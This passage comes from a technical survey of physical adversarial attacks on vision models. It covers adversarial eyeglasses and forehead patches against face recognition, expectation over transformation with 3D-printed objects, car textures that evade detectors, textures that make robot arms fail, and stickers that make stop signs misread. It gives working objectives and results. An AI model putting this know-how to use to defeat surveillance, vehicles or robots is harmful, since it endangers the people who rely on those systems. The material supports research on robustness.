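This gives 0.4 in the example with either palette. Many later papers adopted this form, usually crediting the score to the 2016 paper. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) uses it for patches that hide people from detectors, and *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) uses it for patches that distort distance estimates. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) presents a squared version as the original definition.

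The product is still used, however. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) kept it for the road-sign attack, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) still gives it as the standard formula. Shrestha and colleagues optimised mainly with a smoothed version of the nearest-colour distance, in which the second-nearest colour also influences the result. They kept the old score at a low weight so that others could compare results.

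The score covers colours that a printer cannot produce, but printers also reproduce printable colours inaccurately. Sharif and colleagues corrected for this separately, with a map from requested to printed colours. If a requested grey of 0.6 prints as 0.5, the image file should specify 0.6 wherever the pattern needs 0.5.

In their follow-up, they introduced a method that did not use the score. Instead, they photographed a print of the full colour range and moved every colour in their training images to the nearest one the printer could reproduce. In a statistical analysis of the physical tests, the odds of success fell as patterns became less printable.

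### Wearing the frames

In the 2016 physical test, three of the researchers printed the patterns on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair, and attached them to real glasses. They photographed one another in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the model's confidence also exceeded a threshold that a security-minded operator might set (0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger).

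| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | 97.2% | Male colleague, 24 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Man, 24 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
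| 143 people | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging succeeded in 96% of photographs on average and impersonation in 68%. The impersonation average is misleading because four of the six attempts worked at least 88% of the time and the other two only about 16%. The researchers, who had picked the targets at random, suspected that some people are especially hard for a given wearer to impersonate.

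The younger man needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to get his results against the smaller model. With the standard frames, he did not dodge recognition in any photograph. Sharif and colleagues suggested that he was the only person who wore glasses in that model's training photographs, so the model may have associated glasses with him.

The same effect could have made dodging easier for the others. A model that has never seen someone in glasses may fail to recognise that person in any pair, and the researchers' baseline photographs showed the wearers without the frames. Supporting this, the follow-up found that two comparable models misidentified 8% and 27% of images when Sharif and colleagues digitally added ordinary patterned glasses to faces. Accidental impersonation of a chosen person happened less than 1% of the time, so the high impersonation rates are much stronger evidence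 than the dodging rates that the adversarial patterns worked.

They then trained new models on faces with glasses and tested the 2016 method again. Across four models, dodging succeeded in an average of 67% of video frames and impersonation in 31%. The first author, who had needed larger eyeglass frames in 2016, did not dodge three of the four models in any video frame.

A new method raised these averages to 97% and 70%. It trains a network to generate patterns that fool the model and resemble pictures of real glasses. The researchers wanted this resemblance partly because volunteers could tell the earlier patterns from genuine designs. The impersonation comparison somewhat favours the new method, because when it failed on one target, the researchers tried another, up to four in all, and compared the two methods on the last one.

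The 2016 method also did poorly under varying light in informal trials for the follow-up. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 tests included little variation in pose, distance or light. The new method included a model of how brightness changes the printed colours. Without that model, one wearer's average dodging rate under changing light fell from 88% to 40%.

### Face recognition attacks since then

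Face recognition models have improved considerably since 2016. *AdvHat* (2019) described the models in earlier attacks as "previous generation" and used a printed sticker on a hat to fool ArcFace, then the best public system. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that the original glasses are not effective against state-of-the-art models. Other researchers have since tried face masks, makeup, projected light and infrared. Most have tested their attacks under laboratory conditions. The survey cites 26 such papers and only four that tested complete systems such as phone unlocking.

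Recent attacks still work on some widely used models. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey forehead patch that they designed using ArcFace's similarity scores but not its gradients. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, an older model not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

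The patch did not need colour. In digital tests on ArcFace, the grey patch succeeded 81% of the time and a coloured one 70%, so an attacker can avoid much of the colour problem by printing in grey. The tests also used a piece of another person's forehead as a control. It fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the patch, which suggests that much of the effect on FaceNet came from covering the forehead. On ArcFace, the control succeeded only 6% of the time.

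The phone-screen attack by Leonenkova and colleagues is more relevant to products, because they had no access to the commercial camera's model. Their patterns succeeded more often than three earlier attacks, which worked in 24% to 28% of trials on the same camera. This attack and the forehead patch are both for dodging, and neither study shows that a wearer can pass as a chosen person.

Many deployed systems also run presentation attack detection, which looks for masks, printed photographs and other props before accepting a face. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts adversarial glasses among the attacks this field studies. The 2016 experiments involved no such check. In *Ghost Attack* (2026), researchers got past face recognition and presentation attack detection at once by using Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick, to reflect an image into the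 space between the face and the camera. They built the device from consumer electronics and fooled five open-source face recognition models. This equipment is harder to carry unnoticed than a pair of glasses, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often require special fabrication, extra equipment or a separate calculation for each person.

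## Optimising over many views: robust images and 3D-printed objects

In most of the experiments described so far, the camera stayed in roughly one place. But people walk and drive past most real objects, so cameras see those objects from many angles and distances. Research in 2016 and 2017 found that small changes of viewpoint often made standard attacks fail, which suggested that real systems might not be at much risk.

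In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an adversarial example for its average effect across random views, lighting conditions and distortions. They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle from most angles.

### The objective

EOT adds a transformation $t$ between the attacker's image $x'$ and the model. If $t$ rotates the image by ten degrees and darkens it, the model receives $t(x')$, the rotated and darkened version. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and solves

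$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y_t$ is the target label and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over transformations drawn from $T$.

The first term is the log-probability of the target label. The logarithm gives extra weight to views where the attack is failing, because raising the target's probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to the average as raising it from 50% to 100%.

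The second term penalises visible change. LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. EOT measures this distance after the transformation, so it penalises the change that the model would receive rather than the one in the file. This matters for 3D objects, where one part of a pattern may appear stretched in the camera's view and another part may be hidden. A higher value of the constant $\lambda$ gives a subtler but weaker perturbation.

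### Sampling, averaging and stepping

The number of possible views is unlimited, so the program estimates the average from a sample. At each step, it draws a new batch of random transformations, applies each one to the current image and runs the model on the results. For each result, it backpropagates through the model and then the transformation to compute a gradient for the attacker's image. It averages these gradients, adjusts the image in the average direction and clips colour values to the valid range.

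This procedure works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If $F$ stands for the expression in square brackets above,

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[F(t, x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} F(t, x')\big]$$

To see what averaging does, suppose an image has only two pixels and the attacker cares about two views. The gradient of the target's log-probability is (1, 0.5) in view A and (−0.9, 0.5) in view B. Brightening the first pixel therefore raises the target's probability in A but lowers it in B, while brightening the second raises it in both.

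| Step of length 1 | Change in view A | Change in view B |
|---|---|---|
| Along view A's gradient | +1.12 | −0.58 |
| Along the average gradient, (0.05, 0.5) | +0.60 | +0.41 |

A step fitted to view A alone weakens the attack in view B. Averaged over both views, the first pixel's effects almost cancel, so nearly the whole step changes the second pixel. Over thousands of steps and views, the optimisation removes patterns that work from only one angle and strengthens those that work from many.

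In the same example, the attacker would need a step almost twice as long to gain 1.12 in view A along the average direction. Athalye and colleagues found in practice that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An image that must survive only rotations of up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling.

The eyeglass attack had already averaged over photographs of each wearer, and Eykholt and colleagues sampled real photographs of road signs, as the next section describes. EOT generates its views by computer, so the attacker can have as many as needed without taking photographs. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) later applied the term more broadly, to any attack that uses such transformations, and compared EOT to data augmentation, which means training a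 model on randomly altered copies of its training images.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on flat images, without printing them. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random target label for each, and optimised each image to receive that label under random changes of size, angle, position, brightness and noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each optimised image. Inception v3 classified 70.0% of the transformed originals correctly. For the transformed adversarial images, it gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

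### Random transformations as a defence

Several defences published around 2018 randomly change an image's size and position before classifying it, to try to undo adversarial examples. EOT is well suited to defeating these defences because the attacker can sample the random changes in the same way as camera angles.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that enlarges each image by a random amount and adds a random border. When the defence's designers attacked it, Inception v3 still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. Their perturbations overfitted to the small, fixed set of random patterns used in the attack. The designers had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye et al. used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 out of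 255. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

EOT also defeated random cropping and rescaling. For defences that were both random and non-differentiable, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the straight-through estimator, the shortcut that Xu and colleagues later used with a real printer. Against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, averaging ten gradients at each step reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) similarly reports that averaging over ten samples removed the benefit of random input transformations for models that label every pixel in a scene.

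EOT does not defeat all randomness, however. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) tested a defence that adds a random perturbation to each input, and found that attacking with EOT made no difference to the defence's performance. Averaging improves the attacker's estimate of the gradient, but it can't ensure that one perturbation works against all the random changes. In the extreme case, replacing every pixel with a random value would remove the attack completely, but it would also destroy the image.

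### From images to objects

To attack a 3D object, Athalye and colleagues kept its shape and changed its texture, the flat image that a graphics program wraps around a 3D model to colour its surface. In the objective, $x$ is now the texture and $t(x)$ is a picture of the object from one camera position.

The attack needs to carry the gradient from that picture back to the texture. This is easier than it sounds, because once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

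$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

The matrix $M$ holds the weights and $b$ supplies the background. For example, if a pixel in the picture falls halfway between two texture pixels and the light reduces their brightness to 80%, each texture pixel has a weight of 0.4. Raising one of them by 0.1 raises the pixel in the picture by 0.04.

Backpropagation uses the same weights in the opposite direction. If $Z = Mx + b$ is the rendered picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is

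$$\nabla_x J = M^{\top}\, \nabla_Z J$$

The gradient for each texture pixel is the sum of the gradients of the picture pixels it helped to colour, each multiplied by the texture pixel's weight in that picture pixel. In any one view, texture on the far side of the turtle has zero weight and receives no gradient, so the program needs views from all around to design the whole surface.

Standard renderers already compute which point of the texture appears at each point of the image. The researchers modified one to return this information and recomputed $M$ and $b$ for every new pose. To save time, they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next, so each batch of 40 contained at least eight new ones.

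The table gives the ranges from which they sampled. Colours run from 0 to 1, and distances are in the renderer's own units.

| Property | Flat images | Simulated objects | 3D-printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or camera distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | Up to 22.5° either way | Any | Any |
| Position | Anywhere within the frame | Shift of up to 0.05 | Shift of up to 0.05 |
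| Background | Not varied | Solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 | Solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Light, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | Not varied | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Light, multiplied | Not varied | Not varied | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error in each colour channel, added | Not varied | Not varied | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Error in each colour channel, multiplied | Not varied | Not varied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | Not varied | 0 to 0.1 |

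In simulation, the researchers attacked ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target labels each. Inception v3 gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of 100 random views of each of the 200 adversarial objects, and the correct label in 1.1%. Without the attack, it was correct in 68.8% of views. Success varied much more between objects than between flat images, and was far below average for a minority of objects. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times as large as for the flat images, which fits the rule that a wider range of views needs a larger perturbation.

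### The turtle and the baseball

Manufacturing a real object introduces further errors. The colour map that Sharif and colleagues used for their glasses helps only if the printer makes the same errors every time. But Athalye and colleagues used commercial colour 3D printing, which was noticeably inaccurate and varied in accuracy from one print to the next.

They therefore treated colour error as one more random transformation. With the ranges in the table, a requested value of 0.5 could print as anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, before the lighting changed it further. The texture had to work across that whole range. The researchers expected better printing, or a more detailed model of the printer's colours, to allow a less visible perturbation.

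The researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", with both targets chosen at random. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving the camera up and down. Inception v3 had correctly classified prints of the unaltered objects every time.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
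|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the attack failed to produce its target label, the model often chose a related one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often classified as "coffee" or "bakery". The texture evidently made a group of related labels more likely.

The turtle and the baseball showed for the first time that adversarial objects can work from many directions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. The researchers tested only two objects on one model, to which they had white-box access. They also acknowledged that their photographs were not a random sample of viewpoints, so 82% is the success rate for those photographs, not the probability that the model would classify the turtle as a rifle from an arbitrary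 camera position.

EOT also gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. The turtle's texture was optimised for any rotation but only a narrow range of distances, the farthest being 20% greater than the nearest. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well the texture would work at, for example, five times the distance. The attack can also fail within the distribution if the transformations vary too widely or the limit on visible change is too tight.

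A later study, *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 printed objects, ten times as many. Half were designed against the classifier ResNet-101 and half against DenseNet-121. The researchers circled each object with a smartphone for about 20 seconds in front of each of three backgrounds, and classified 200 video frames per object and background. The models gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the model and background. The attack had used only white backgrounds during optimisation, so here it did work with backgrounds outside the distribution it was optimised over.

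Huang and colleagues reconstructed each object from a few photographs instead of starting from a ready-made 3D model. They used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small neural network that learns the colour and density of every point in space. They then applied EOT to the part of the network that produces the colours, and moved points on the surface slightly. Changing the network's parameters restricts the attack to textures the network can easily produce, which look more like natural patterns than noise.

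This restriction also made the textures less specific to one model. In simulation, an attack that directly changed the surface colours reached its target in 99.9% of views on ResNet-101, the model whose gradients it used, but in fewer than 9% on each of ten other classifiers. The restricted attack reached its target in 89% of views on ResNet-101 and in 52% to 89% on the others.

Changing the rendering software lowered the success rate even against the same model. On ResNet-101, it fell from 89% to 84% when Huang and colleagues rendered the objects with Blender, and to 61% with MeshLab. A texture's success can thus depend on how a particular program draws light and colour, as well as on the views included in the optimisation.

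### Changing the shape

An attacker can also change an object's shape instead of its colour. Graphics programs usually store a shape as a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. Moving a corner of a triangle tilts the surface around it, which changes how much light the surface reflects towards the camera and therefore the pixels in the image.

The equation $t(x) = Mx + b$ does not cover this case, because moving the corners changes $M$ itself. The attacker needs a differentiable renderer, a graphics program that can also compute how each pixel would change if a corner moved. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, used one to attack 3D models in a single colour, such as aeroplanes and chairs, which people recognise by shape alone. They added a penalty that keeps the surface smooth:

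$$\sum_{i} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the distance and direction in which corner $i$ has moved, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The penalty is zero if all the corners move together and large if one moves very differently from its neighbours. It favours smooth changes in shape, just as total variation favoured smooth changes in colour on the eyeglass frames.

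With a fixed camera and light, the altered shapes produced the target label almost every time on both DenseNet and Inception v3. The largest changes were in sharply curved areas near the camera, such as edges, where a small movement strongly affects shading. People hardly noticed the changes. In a test, 49 participants saw each image for two seconds and then chose between the true label and the target label. They chose the true label 99% of the time.

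The attack was much less reliable when the camera moved. Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes for several camera angles at once and tested them on 20 new angles within the same range:

| Views used in the attack | 15° range of angles | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Using more views helped at every range, as the reasoning behind EOT predicts. But even with 15 views, the attack reached its target less than half the time over a 60-degree range, while the turtle's texture worked from viewpoints all around it.

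Xiao and colleagues did not print any of the shapes, but they tested them in Mitsuba, a more realistic renderer that simulates light bouncing between surfaces. With the camera and lights unchanged, about 60% of the altered shapes still caused an error, but few produced the target label. A real camera would differ from the original renderer in more ways than Mitsuba does, so a printed shape would probably do worse unless the attack allowed for those differences. In a few demonstrations, the researchers varied their estimates of the camera position and lighting during optimisation to allow for some of these differences, and the targeted attack then worked in Mitsuba.

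Huang and colleagues found that changing only the shape rarely achieved a targeted attack if the object still had to look natural. However, adding small shape changes to a changed texture helped against other models. This may be because shape affects an image only indirectly, through shading and outline, while a texture can put almost any colour anywhere on the surface.

### Textures for vehicles

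Much of the later work on 3D objects has tried to hide cars from object detectors, models that find and label each object in a scene. Cars suit adversarial textures because other drivers see them from every side. Wang, Yao and colleagues note in their survey that a flat patch works only from particular viewpoints, while a texture designed for the whole surface can follow its curves.

Early attempts could not pass gradients through the simulator. According to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a 2018 attack got around this with a neural network trained to imitate the renderer, and a 2020 attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate patterns. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that such search algorithms had trouble finding the best pattern. Most attacks since then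 have used differentiable renderers.

These differentiable renderers simplify light and materials to provide gradients, which makes their images less realistic. The most realistic simulators, such as the game engine Unreal, provide no gradients. *UNDREAM* (2025) connects the two, so an attacker can optimise an object in a realistic scene while controlling the weather, lighting, background and camera path. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples* similarly combines a differentiable renderer with one that models the physics of light more closely.

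Another approach is to build the simulation from photographs. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) notes that researchers have extended differentiable-rendering attacks to NeRF and to Gaussian splatting, a faster method that represents a scene as soft, coloured blobs. Ordinary Gaussian splatting is poorly suited to designing a paint scheme because it lets each blob change colour with the viewing direction. An attack can then give the car different patterns from the left and right that a single coat of paint cannot reproduce.

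Lou and colleagues solved this by separating the car's own colour from the light falling on it. The attack changes only the colour, and the program can then show the same car under different lighting.

They also criticised EOT's use of an average. An attack with an average success rate of 90% may work nine times out of ten from every direction, or always from nine directions and never from the tenth. In the second case, a detector viewing the car from the tenth direction detects it every time. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier car textures failed at similar combinations of angle and height, probably because of the car's shape and the parts the texture did not cover.

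Their method therefore samples difficult conditions more often. It keeps a running score $s_i$ of how badly the attack has been doing in each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and chooses combination $i$ with probability

$$P(c_i) = \frac{\exp(s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult cases. With $\tau = 1$ and only two combinations, scores of 2 and 1 would give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the scores were always up to date, this would amount to minimising a smooth approximation of the worst case instead of the average.

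In simulation, the extra sampling of difficult conditions strengthened the attack, but the more realistic lighting, which came from separating colour and light, strengthened it more. Lou and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds the car. Across six detectors, the full method reduced it from 0.61 to 0.07. The score was 0.10 without the extra sampling and 0.13 without the separation of colour and light.

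For the physical test, they printed the textures as stickers for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each version from 20 to 50 centimetres away. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model that they had also used to compute the gradients. The new texture reduced average precision from 0.91 to 0.28, only slightly lower than the 0.33 achieved with ACTIVE, a texture from 2023.

The test also showed that lighting can make a large difference. GCAC, a texture from 2025, lowered the score to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. The new texture lowered it to 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light.

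A toy car on which someone has placed stickers is still far from a real car in traffic, and the choice of detector matters too. When Lou and colleagues tested their texture in simulation on two stronger detectors, GLIP and DINO, average precision fell only from 0.94 to 0.67 and from 0.90 to 0.74. Both still found the car in most cases. (A later section covers a car wrap from August 2026.)

### Textures for objects that robots handle

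*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses EOT to attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The attacker changes the texture of an object the robot has to pick up, so that the robot fails at its task.

MuJoCo, the usual robot simulator, provides no gradients for an object's appearance. Chen and colleagues used it to simulate the robot and draw the scene, but drew the target object with a differentiable renderer, using the same pose, camera and lighting. They pasted the object into MuJoCo's image, which gave them gradients for the texture without rebuilding the simulator. The two renderers had to match closely. Without matching geometry, the robot's task failure rate fell from 88% to 66%.

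The hundreds of frames in a robot's task are not equally important. Like Lou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted one, but they gave more weight to moments when the scene was changing quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement had a weight of 0.20. The attack made the robot fail 88% of the time with the new weights and 82% with equal weights.

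These rates are for OpenVLA, which failed 24% of the simulated tasks without an attack. Random noise on the object raised this to only 31%, so the object's unfamiliar appearance explains little of the attack's effect. The newer model π0.5 failed 3% of tasks normally and 69% under attack.

Chen and colleagues also compared their textures with flat adversarial patches. In simulation, a patch made the robot fail every time from the original viewpoint, more often than the texture did. But the patch's success rate fell to 67% when the camera angle changed and to 63% when the object turned, while the texture's stayed above 80%. With 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm, the texture caused failures in about 67% of trials, compared with 41% to 51% for an ordinary patch and 50% to 57% for a patch optimised with EOT.

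## Stickers on road signs and household objects

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign from changing distances and angles. An attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Road signs also have large areas of a single colour, so a perturbation is harder to hide on a sign than in a detailed photograph. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack designed for these conditions, called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). A few black and white stickers caused a classifier to classify a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In 2018 the same group published a revised version, with Eykholt as first author, that generalised the method and added two household objects.

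The researchers gave the attacker white-box access, following the security principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows exactly how the system works. They assumed the attacker could not tamper with the car's computer, because an attacker who could do that would not need stickers.

### The objective, term by term

In the revised version, Eykholt and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

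$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\; NPS(M_x \cdot \delta) \;+\; \lambda\,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, and $J$ is the loss for that label.

The mask $M_x$ appears in every term. It is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. Suppose a row of four pixels has the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) and the proposed changes are (0.3, −0.5, 0.9, 0.2). Multiplying the two pixel by pixel leaves (0, −0.5, 0.9, 0). The proposed changes to the first and last pixels don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and the optimisation doesn't update them. This keeps the perturbation off the background, as the eyeglass attack kept its colours on the frames.

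The term $\lambda\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p$ penalises the size of the perturbation, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the perturbation fainter. The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured, and this choice strongly affects where the stickers go. $NPS$ is the non-printability score from the eyeglass attack, in its original product form.

The last term is the average loss over a collection $X^V$ of pictures of the sign. Some are real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. For the poster attacks described below, Evtimov and colleagues used 34 photographs, none of which came from the classifier's training or test data. The revised version adds synthetic variations by cropping the pictures at random, changing their brightness and distorting them geometrically. Averaging serves the same purpose here as in EOT. Real photographs include effects such as glare and the camera's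 processing, so nobody has to model them. However, Wiyatno and colleagues point out that photographing every target object under many conditions is expensive and may not scale.

The alignment function $T_i$ transforms the perturbation to match the sign in photograph $x_i$, so that each sticker stays on the same part of the sign. If the sign is tilted, for example, $T_i$ tilts the perturbation by the same amount before it is added. The two road-sign classifiers in these experiments took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so even small misplacements matter. For a sticker 10 pixels from the sign's centre, a tilt of 10 degrees moves the correct position by 1.7 pixels. The 2017 version had no alignment function. It cropped and rescaled the photographs to the classifier's input size, then added one fixed perturbation to all of them.

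### Finding the sensitive areas

A sticker does little on a part of the sign that hardly influences the classifier. To find the influential parts, the researchers ran the optimisation twice, with a different size penalty each time.

In the first pass, the mask covered the whole octagon and the penalty was the L1 norm, which favours large changes at few pixels, as in the ballot tests. This concentrated the perturbation in a few small regions. The researchers then drew a new mask covering only those regions and reran the optimisation with the L2 norm.

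An example shows why the two penalties behave so differently. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and changing pixel A lowers the loss by 3 per unit of change, while changing pixel B lowers it by only 0.5. If the optimisation has already changed A by 1, also changing B by 0.1 would lower the loss by a further 0.05.

| Penalty | Size before | Size after | Extra penalty | Worth changing B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
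| L1 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.1 | No |
| L2 | 1 | √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005 | 0.005 | Yes |

The L1 norm increases by the same amount for every unit of change to a pixel, so the optimisation changes only the pixels that strongly affect the loss. Under the L2 norm, small changes to more pixels barely increase the norm of an already large perturbation, so the optimisation also uses weaker pixels and fills the area that the mask allows.

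For the stop sign and the classifier LISA-CNN, the optimisation produced solid black and solid white rectangles. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this to the small area, because with few pixels to change, the optimisation pushes each one all the way to black or white.

### Why the stickers look like vandalism

The researchers made three kinds of perturbation. The "subtle poster" is a full-size print of the sign with faint changes all over it, which the attacker cuts to shape and lays over the real sign. It looks like a faded stop sign. The other two are sets of stickers for an existing sign. One spells out "LOVE HATE" in the style of graffiti, and the other consists of rectangles, which the researchers call abstract art.

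A sticker large enough to change the classifier's answer is also large enough for people to see, so the mask imitates something people often see on road signs and tend to ignore. The researchers wanted the stickers to "hide in the human psyche", but they did not test this on people and listed a user study as future work. Few people would misread a stop sign with four or five rectangles on it, but someone might report the sign or remove the stickers.

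The "LOVE HATE" stickers worked less often than the rectangles. Evtimov and colleagues suspect that the letters missed the sensitive areas, since stickers that imitate graffiti have to go where letters would go. The two designs also differ in shape and in the area they cover, so the comparison does not confirm this explanation.

The researchers printed the complete altered sign, cut out the stickers, and used the rest of the print as a stencil to position them. White areas on ordinary paper looked too dull in the photographs, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels also blended the stickers with the red around them. At that resolution, one pixel covers almost an inch of a 30-inch sign, so much of a narrow sticker shares pixels with the surrounding red. To compensate, they made all the stickers larger than the optimisation had specified.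 The success rates below are for these adjusted stickers, and an attacker who printed the computed pattern unchanged could expect worse results.

### Fifteen camera positions and a drive past

There was no standard way to test a physical attack, so Evtimov and colleagues proposed one in two stages. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions:

| Distance | Angles from head-on |
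|---|---|
| 5 feet | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 feet | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 and 20 feet | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet | 0° |

They photographed an unaltered sign from the same positions. If $c^{d,g}$ is the picture of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $A(c^{d,g})$ is the matching picture of the altered sign, the success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(A(c^{d,g})) = y^* \;\text{and}\; f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\big]}{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\big]}$$

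where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Positions from which the classifier misreads even the clean sign drop out of both sums. Unlike the destruction rate, this measure counts only the target label as a success for the attacker.

In the drive-by test, a smartphone mounted on a car recorded video of the sign from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it. The car drove along a straight track at speeds that varied between 0 and 20 mph. The researchers drove in a mostly empty car park, used their own signs, and had a colleague hold the sign in place. They took every tenth frame from two consecutive videos, cropped it to the sign and gave it to the classifier. Taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

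### Results on two sign classifiers

LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 kinds of US road sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN distinguishes 43 kinds, mostly German, and classified 95.7% correctly. The researchers had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's data with US ones. The table shows how often each attack produced its target label.

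| Attack | Classifier | Target label | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Art stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Poster over right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | – |
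| Art stickers on stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The classifiers correctly labeled the clean signs in both kinds of test. They also correctly labeled a printed poster of each sign without a perturbation, so the poster's paper and ink do not explain the attack's success.

The whole-sign poster worked best, probably because it could change the most pixels. Faint perturbations often failed in the 2016 experiment with printed photographs, but RP2 averages over photographs of the real sign, which favours changes that still work when photographed. It also has no fixed cap on the change to each pixel. On the right-turn sign, the researchers restricted the changes to the arrow and raised $\lambda$ to keep them faint. The attack still caused an error in all 15 photographs, but in four of them the classifier's output was another warning sign or a yield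 sign instead of the target.

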